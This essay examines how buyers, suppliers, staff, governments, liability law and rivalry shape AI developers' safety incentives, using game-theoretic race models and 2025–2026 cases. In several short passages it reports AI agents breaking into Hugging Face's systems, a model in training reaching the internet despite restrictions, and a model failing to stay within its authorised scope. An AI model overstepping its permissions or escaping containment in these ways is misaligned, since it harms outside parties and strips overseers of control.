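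The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the idea in *American Capitalism* (1952). A few firms dominated many American industries by then, and he argued that pressure from the other side of the market kept them from exploiting everyone else. A powerful seller gives its customers a reason to become powerful too, and a powerful employer gives its workers a reason to organise. One of his examples was the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which in the 1930s bought tyres from Goodyear for 29% to 40% less than the market price. He thought governments should help people who were too scattered to organise by themselves, such as farmers.

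George Stigler objected in 1954 that bargaining between two powerful parties need not benefit the public, since they may share the profit that one of them used to take. Suppose a retailer grows large enough to bargain a manufacturer's price down from 10 to 7. Competitors will force the retailer to pass on some of the saving, but without them it can keep most of the 3. On this view, competition among retailers protects shoppers, and a retailer's bargaining power only helps if that competition exists.

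American drug buying raises the same doubt. Large middlemen called pharmacy benefit managers negotiate rebates with drugmakers on behalf of insurers. In *Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?*, Che (2025) points out that their market power helps them bargain but may weaken their incentive to act for consumers, and that the rebates may inflate list prices.

Stigler's objection is even more serious when the concern is safety. A large customer could negotiate a lower price from an AI developer and pass on all the savings without making the system any safer for people outside the deal.

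### What makes a buyer strong

Suppose a deal between a developer and a buyer is worth 100 to the two of them together. In the simplest model of bargaining, each side first gets what it could have had without the deal, and they split the rest equally. If the buyer's outside option is worth *b* and the developer's is worth *d*, the buyer gets

*b* + (100 − *b* − *d*) / 2.

Suppose a deal between a buyer and an AI developer is worth 100 in total, and they split equally whatever it adds beyond what each could get elsewhere. If neither has an alternative, the buyer gets 50. If the buyer could get 40 from another developer, the deal adds only 60, so the buyer gets 40 plus half of 60, or 70.

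In this model, size alone does not get buyers a larger share of a deal's value. If ten buyers with no alternative negotiate together, the deal is worth 1,000 and they get 500, which is still 50 each. The developer would lose ten times as much if talks failed, but so would the buyers as a group.

The developer's alternatives also matter. If it could earn 40 by selling the same computing capacity to another waiting customer, a buyer with no alternative gets only 30. Galbraith accepted that countervailing power stops working when demand exceeds supply. While Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the spring of 2026, even large customers probably had less influence over it than their spending would normally give them.

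Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, used the wholesale prices American buyers paid for 132 antibiotics between 1992 and 1996 to separate the effect of a buyer's size from the effect of having alternative suppliers. Drugstore chains buy far more than independent drugstores, but both have to fill whatever prescription a customer brings in. Both can choose among suppliers when several companies make generic copies of a drug, but neither can when a patent protects it.

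Chains got no discount on patented drugs. They paid 0.3% less than independents for branded drugs that had lost their patents, and 1.7% less for generics with a single maker, though the 1.7% difference was only marginally significant. The discount was about zero for generics with several makers, probably because competition had already pushed the price close to cost for everyone.

Hospitals got much lower prices than drugstores because they can refuse to stock a drug and tell their doctors to prescribe a similar one. They paid about 8% less for patented drugs and 33% less for branded drugs that faced generic copies. Ellison and Snyder had no data on hospitals' relative size, so comparing them with drugstores is a less direct test than comparing drugstores with each other. Some of the gap is hard to explain, since hospitals paid 15% less even for generics with several makers, and drugstores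 could choose among those makers too. But a British inquiry into groceries found a similar pattern. Large supermarkets got discounts on their own-label goods, which many suppliers can make, but no significant discount on suppliers' brands.

A group of universities that buys AI tools together can therefore expect little bargaining power from its size unless its members would accept another developer's model. Open-weight models help the group bargain, as generic drugs helped hospitals, even if the group never uses one.

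### Suppliers that are also owners

Developers depend heavily on a few suppliers. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that, as of 2024, Nvidia made most of the specialised chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out computing power. These companies could refuse to supply a reckless developer, and training a frontier model without them would be very difficult.

Chip and cloud suppliers have little commercial reason to insist on safeguards. Nvidia earns more when developers train larger models, and cloud companies earn more when customers use them. A supplier might insist on safeguards if it feared liability or a scandal, but safeguards that delay a training run also delay the supplier's sales. Governments have more reason to use the suppliers' leverage over developers. The US Commerce Department, for example, has announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies'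 remote access to AI chips, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

Investors have a stronger interest in safety, because a disaster could make their shares worthless. But they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the developer does to others. A pension fund with shares in many companies has more reason to worry, since an accident that hurt the whole economy would also reduce the value of its other shares. Such funds usually own too little of any developer to direct it, though, and they can't buy shares in a private developer on a stock exchange.

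Several of the largest investors in AI developers are also their suppliers or competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power and resells its models. According to AI Central, its stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon could lose some of that gain, and a large customer, if it fought Anthropic publicly over safety.

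Owning part of a rival also makes competing with it less profitable. Suppose Microsoft's own assistant wins a customer from ChatGPT, and the customer is worth $10 in profit to either company. Microsoft gains $10 but loses $2.70 through its 27% stake in OpenAI, for a net gain of $7.30. It still has a reason to compete, but it gains about a quarter less than if it owned none of OpenAI.

Supply deals between competitors can have a similar effect. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power. In a ProMarket article, Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI industry, valued the deal at $45 billion. She worries that SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's plans from how Anthropic uses the chips, or gain leverage by threatening worse service. SpaceX might also compete less hard if Claude's success brings SpaceX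 revenue. This last effect is weak if Anthropic has to pay a fixed amount, or if SpaceX could easily rent the chips to someone else.

Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Jing also writes that Nvidia could favour these companies by supplying them first while chips are scarce, though she acknowledges that no public evidence suggests it has done so.

The defence of these arrangements is that they fund competition that would not otherwise exist. A young developer needs billions of dollars and many chips before it has much revenue, and few ordinary investors can supply both. Amazon's and Google's money helped Anthropic become a serious competitor to OpenAI, and SpaceX's chips help Anthropic serve customers whose usage it might otherwise have to limit. The UK's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships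 with Anthropic. It decided that none fell within its jurisdiction to investigate mergers, so it did not rule on whether the deals weaken competition.

How much an investment helps competition depends heavily on its conditions. Jing reports that the Federal Trade Commission found Microsoft and Amazon had in effect made their investments conditional on OpenAI and Anthropic spending money on the investor's own cloud. OpenAI considered Microsoft's requirements so restrictive that it threatened antitrust action. It later signed a cloud deal with Amazon, which also agreed to invest billions. Having a second possible backer gave OpenAI an outside option, which strengthens a buyer. But the deal also gave Amazon a stake in two of the leading developers, so one more large company now has an interest in OpenAI's success.

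### Cutting off Cursor

Large business customers often have bargaining power because they can test models from several developers. They mostly want lower prices, reliable service and protection for their own data. Meeting these demands can make a system safer for the customer's staff and clients, but a company that buys a coding tool has little reason to negotiate over whether the same model helps strangers break into computers.

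A developer can also put pressure on its customer, as OpenAI did with Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and provide no new ones in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership.

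OpenAI said it could not trust companies controlled by Elon Musk to keep to its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms by distilling OpenAI's models, or using their output to train its own. OpenAI also said it had to make sure that customers used its upcoming model, Astra, properly. This concern is hard to separate from rivalry, because a cutoff could both prevent misuse and make a competitor's product less attractive. Anthropic has acted similarly. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and later revoked OpenAI's own access.

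Cursor had good alternatives to relying on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts or another company's cloud. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Anthropic had another reason to help Cursor, because it was buying computing power from Cursor's new owner.

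OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement gives Grok Build access to OpenAI's latest models and includes stronger protections on how the models and their outputs are used. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch about the motives, including that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it computing power.

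Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether the new protections will reduce misuse or mainly stop SpaceX from distilling OpenAI's models. A small company that had built its whole product on one OpenAI model would probably have had to accept whatever OpenAI asked. Even Cursor may have fewer alternatives in the future, because it had built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and it told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

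### Staff who might leave

Few people can build frontier models, and those people can find another job within days. This gives an AI developer's employees unusual power over it. They also know more about what the developer is doing than almost anyone outside it, so they can object to risks that customers never see.

OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023. The company's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

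The staff won because they had an excellent outside option and were ready to use it together. But their victory removed directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors. The board barely explained its decision, and many employees may have thought it would ruin the company, so they had not necessarily chosen money over safety. They did have money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff paid largely in shares lose money when their employer gives up profitable business, so they are less independent than their job prospects suggest.

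In 2018, about 4,000 Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The petition changed the company's policy for almost seven years, but it gave staff no way to enforce the promise once managers changed their minds.

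A developer can also make it costly for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This gave people who left over safety concerns a strong financial reason not to tell customers why they had left. OpenAI abandoned the practice after press reports.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was a more recent attempt to apply pressure, this time over the speed of AI development. A letter is voice, in Hirschman's sense, and it carries more weight when managers fear that the people behind it will leave. Dario Amodei made his own proposal to pace development two months after the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced him. The threat to leave will carry less weight if AI systems take over more of the research, and workers throughout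 the economy may eventually face the same problem.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments buy AI systems as well as regulating them, so a government that wanted safer AI could make safety a condition of its contracts. In 2026, the US Defense Department used its buying power in the opposite direction.

The department had begun using Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government, and in July it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This is Anthropic's account, from a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If it is accurate, the department had won most of what it wanted before the dispute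 became public.

The department then demanded the rest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work.

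An ordinary customer can withdraw only its own business. The Defense Department could also stop thousands of other companies from using Claude on military contracts, and some of them may stop using it entirely to avoid separating military work from the rest. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it is unclear whether a contractor may keep, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude.

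The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In the spring, a California court blocked a broader government ban on Claude, while an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's own ban (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). The final rulings also differed. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not fit that description, and that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

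On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear losing functions it considered necessary. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted over the contract and not over Anthropic's public statements.

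Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. If she is right, other developers now have a reason to offer the government fewer safeguards from the start.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The ban applies to Defense Department work, and the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

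The department's supporters can argue that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. A general who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that can change the model has power over the army using it. But whether or not the department was right to want that control, it was bargaining for fewer restrictions, and the people Anthropic's two restrictions protect had no part in the negotiation.

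Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. It gained more when people angry with OpenAI boycotted ChatGPT, and the Washington court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would have found refusing much harder.

The department had an alternative too, because it could buy from OpenAI. Axios reported that the department accepted limits similar to Anthropic's in its deal with OpenAI, so having a second supplier did not immediately get it a contract without restrictions. But a second supplier did let the department punish Anthropic without giving up frontier AI. The department's buying power could also support safety. For example, a bill in the US Senate deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

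## Does rivalry push AI developers to take more risk?

People can punish a company by leaving only if they already deal with it. If a fraudster uses an AI agent to empty someone's bank account, the victim may have no subscription with the developer to cancel. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial. The courts choose and pay for the software, but its errors mostly hurt the defendants.

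In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model involved was unreleased. It therefore had no customers who could have stopped buying it.

A monopolist would also have little commercial reason to prevent such externalities. But rivalry can make them worse, because a developer that spends time on precautions may fall behind one that doesn't. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. Competition among developers and states ranked second for severity, with the same average score as the top risk. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that, without further precautions, such competition would cause a catastrophe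 within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions, and people who agree to join a long study of AI risk may be more worried than most. The experts also thought that users and the public were the most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing them.

### A race between two developers

A small game shows how rivalry can make carelessness pay. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real company.

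Two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A hasty developer beats a careful one 70% of the time. A careful winner has no accidents, but a hasty winner has a 20% chance of an accident that costs it 50 and outsiders 500. The loser gets nothing.

A hasty winner can therefore expect 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90. The table shows what a developer can expect from each choice.

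| Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Hasty | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | 0.5 × 90 = 45 |

Haste gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both developers are hasty and get 45 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Outsiders lose 100 on average, which is more than the two developers make between them. A developer with no rival would take care, because it would win the prize anyway and would lose 10 by being hasty.

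If the winner had to pay for all the damage, an accident would cost it 550. A hasty winner could then expect to lose 10, so care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the winner's assets cap its loss at 150, a hasty winner can expect to gain 70. Against a careful rival, a developer can then expect 50 if it is careful and 49 if it is hasty. Against a hasty rival, it can expect 30 if it is careful and 35 if it is hasty. Each developer now does best by matching the other, so two careful developers would stay careful and two hasty ones would stay hasty.

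A developer in this position has to guess what its rival will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care pays when

50*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 49*p* + 35(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 5/6, or about 83%.

The law can change a developer's choice without making it pay the full cost of an accident. In this game the full cost is 550, but care is always better once an accident costs the winner more than 200. Haste is always better if an accident costs the winner less than about 143.

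### When markets, liability and regulation are enough

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue that most companies sell reasonably safe products because customers avoid dangerous goods, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. Pressure from customers is enough if they and the company both know how safe the product is, customers buy accordingly, and nobody else gets hurt. Courts and regulators are there for cases where these conditions fail.

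They doubted that the three together were strong enough for AI. Buyers can't judge the systems, regulators struggle to understand them, and damage could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Developers can also misjudge their own products, and even the prospect of a costly accident won't lead them to prevent a risk they don't know about. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

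Rivalry weakens the incentives for safety further if coming first is worth much more than coming second. A developer that cuts its safety work moves up the ranking and pushes the others down, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. This is what "a race to the bottom" usually means.

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they don't race to sell untested pills. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have already made unsafe drugs expensive for their makers, so even the lowest level of safety that competition leads to is acceptable to most people. They also compare the race between AI developers to a price war, in which every seller would prefer high prices but gains by undercutting the others. Unlike a price war, which benefits customers at the sellers' expense, a race on safety harms the public by reducing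 its protection.

The value of coming first in AI is uncertain. Latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues accept that companies have much less reason to hurry if these benefits outweigh the advantage of being first. Goldstein and Salib argue that followers can stay about six months behind at a fraction of the cost, which also suggests there is less reason to hurry. But when rivals are close, each is tempted to take more risk, since a small cut in safety may be enough to change who leads. The close competition that lets ChatGPT's customers switch to another product may therefore increase the danger to everyone else.

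The paper lists five things that make companies more likely to take care together, and each corresponds to a number in the game. The first is trust, or *p*. The others are a higher payoff when both developers are careful (50 in this game), a higher payoff for a developer that is careful alone (30), a lower payoff for one that is hasty alone (63) and a lower payoff when both are hasty (45). A fine for accidents, for example, lowers both payoffs for haste. Real developers also meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Askell and colleagues therefore consider one-round games like this one too pessimistic.

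### When developers know who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know more about each other, even though trust might seem to require such knowledge.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

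With *μ* set to 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the other team could overtake it with a level just below 0.1. The other team would then have almost a 10% chance of success, which is better than the payoff of 0 it gets by losing. The leader therefore goes no higher than 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could go up to 0.6, because the other team would rather let it win than overtake it with a project that will probably end in disaster.

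Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close, so they choose a safety level that suits an average race. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. In this model complete ignorance is always safest, but knowing everyone's capability isn't always worse than knowing only one's own. More teams usually increase the danger, as in the table. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field is then more likely to contain a strong team that can win without skimping on safety.

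AI developers already know roughly where their rivals stand from public tests. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI wants the measure to help set shared safety thresholds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing this progress without any agreement on safety could make the race more dangerous. The real effect is probably small, because developers' perplexity scores are hard to compare, as Pachocki acknowledges.

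The model is highly simplified. It has one winner and a definite end, while real developers keep releasing new AI systems and can each cause accidents. A disaster in the model also hurts all the teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and the model includes no one besides the teams. The teams cut corners even though a disaster leaves them with nothing, because losing to a rival can be nearly as bad. Making accidents more painful for developers may therefore not be enough to stop them from cutting corners if losing the race would also ruin them.

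Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. Three developers divide their computing power between research, safety and customers as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human experts in every field. When they race, this advance takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If only one developer slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on the rule binding all three.

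These figures can't show that developers are racing. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that each racing developer would spend half its computing power on research. The model also leaves developers' dealings with customers out of their payoffs, so it can't show whether customers would restrain them.

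Gan also finds that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every developer published its research findings at once. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because a team that learns only that a rival is ahead has a reason to cut corners, while a team that also gets the rival's methods has already caught up.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers had people play a simplified race in which the unsafe option was faster. Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game can't reproduce the pressures on a company, but the result suggests that developers trying to catch up may be more dangerous than the leader.

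### The case that safety pays

The usual reply to these models is that customers want safe products. In the two-developer game, that preference can make care the better choice even if a hasty developer is still more likely to win than a careful one. If it reduced the hasty developer's chance of winning from 70% to below 55%, being careful would give a higher payoff whatever the rival did, even if an accident reduced the winner's payoff by only 50.

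How far this protects outsiders depends on the kind of safety. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because the agent might damage the bank's own systems. An agent that stays within its instructions is also less likely to break into someone else's systems, so the market rewards a developer for protecting outsiders in this way, but it gives much less reward for refusing to help a customer commit fraud.

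An accident can also hurt the developer beyond the direct damage. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, and Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing they need. A serious accident could lead to stricter laws for the whole industry, so every developer has a reason to fear its rivals' accidents, but its own precautions can't prevent them.

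*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even without such costs, racing isn't in a developer's or a country's own interest, because winning would bring smaller gains than people think and racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival copied whatever the first developer did, the first developer would get 50 in the game for care and 45 for haste, so it would do better to be careful. Gan's developers copy one another only in part, and it isn't known how closely real ones would.

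Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and work for companies usually care about more than profit, so treating developers as pure profit-seekers gives something like a worst case. But a developer that holds back on principle still needs enough customers and investors to keep competing.

### Promises and pauses

Two changes to Anthropic's safety policy fit the race account well. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for such a change is that a pause by one careful developer mainly lets less careful ones take the lead. But leads in AI have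 been short, so a developer that pauses only when it is well ahead will rarely have to pause.

OpenAI had made a more limited exception in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, allowed OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

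In the same year, however, both developers held back voluntarily. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said the paused work would wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

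On 20 September a model in training got onto the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The 11-day figure comes from a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on a safety policy that OpenAI published in November. The policy requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI acknowledges will slow its releases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

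Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Six weeks is a long time in an industry where the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The simple game does not describe these companies exactly, because it predicts that neither would have stopped.

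Some of this restraint may have other explanations. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents or evidence of dangerous capabilities, when a second accident would have been especially damaging. Delaying training also frees computing power for paying customers, and Anthropic had been short of computing power in the spring. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise what it gave up by pausing, because it was arguing for shared standards. It wants them so that more cautious developers are not at "a competitive disadvantage", as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes it. Antitrust law partly determines whether rivals may agree on such standards.

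The pauses show that rivalry doesn't force developers to ignore every danger they find. But they lasted weeks, and the developers chose when to end them. The policy changes concern what a developer would do in a longer stand-off with a less careful rival, and in that situation the argument that rivalry pushes developers to take more risk still looks strong.

### Suing instead of leaving

People who have never bought anything from a company can't take their business elsewhere, but liability law lets them sue it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law already requires companies to take reasonable care towards everyone they foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit the duty owed to a customer, but outsiders haven't signed one.

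Under this standard, called negligence, a victim must show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, the company pays even if it took every precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify for strict liability, but courts are reluctant to extend it to new activities.

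Victims also have to connect their injury to the developer. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one. If the thief misused the model, the court may ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. Developers' own public warnings make it easier to show that they could, but American states have reached different answers on similar claims against gun makers. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Some harms, such as damage to public debate, may not count as injuries.

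Rivalry can weaken liability too. Courts often treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. If every developer drops the same precaution, a victim loses that evidence. A court can still find a whole industry negligent, as an American appeals court did in 1932 over tugboats without working radios, but such a case is harder to win.

Very large harms are a further problem, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest, which would give them a financial reason to watch one another.

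The two-developer game suggests that the details of this proposal matter. Suppose each developer's losses are capped at 150, and the loser of the race must now pay up to 150 towards damage that the winner can't cover. A careful developer facing a hasty rival can expect

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 150 = 9,

while two hasty developers can expect 20 each. Care now pays only if a developer is about 92% sure that its rival will be careful, up from 83%. The careful developer is worse off because it is more likely to lose the race and then has to pay for the winner's accident. But two careful developers now get 30 more each than two hasty ones, compared with 15 more before, so they have a stronger reason to inspect each other and agree on precautions.

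Friedman would also make riskier developers pay a larger share. If a careful developer in the game owed no more than 70, being careful would be the better choice whatever its rival did. However, his suggested measures of riskiness include computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is.

Under a shared liability law passed in 1975, every American nuclear reactor operator must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. But the operators did not set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider this organisation more successful than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it.

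Insurance could make developers pay for risk before an accident happens. Suppose the developers in the game had to insure against another 100 of damage beyond their own assets, and the insurer charged a hasty winner 20, the average cost of covering it. A hasty winner could then expect 50 instead of 70, and care would always pay better. But if the insurer couldn't tell careful developers from hasty ones, it would charge them the same, and insurance would give them no reason to be careful. An insurer may be able to learn more than a customer can, since it can refuse to cover a developer that won't allow an inspection.

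Compensation does little for people killed in a catastrophe, whether or not insurance covers it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say they would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. A regulator can require precautions before anyone is hurt, even against harms that no developer could afford to pay for.

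## May rival AI developers agree to slow down?

In the two-developer game, a binding agreement to be careful would leave both companies and the public better off. But two companies can also both gain by agreeing to raise their prices, because customers who dislike the new price have no better alternative. Agreements between competitors are therefore suspect under American law, including agreements about how fast to improve a product.

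If all the leading developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers who wanted better models would find the same fault with every developer, like the customers Hirschman described. Developers might also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Training costs are growing fast, and a developer can spend less on training without losing customers as long as its rivals spend less too. Developers' support for an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it would make AI safer.

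### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown how badly agents could behave. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

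Amodei wanted developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. He also wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can break into software by itself. Its developer would have to show that it met agreed safety standards before training it further or releasing it. Other limits could cover the computing power that developers use for training, how they structure training runs, and how far they use AI to improve AI. Amodei hoped that democratic governments would eventually reach a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

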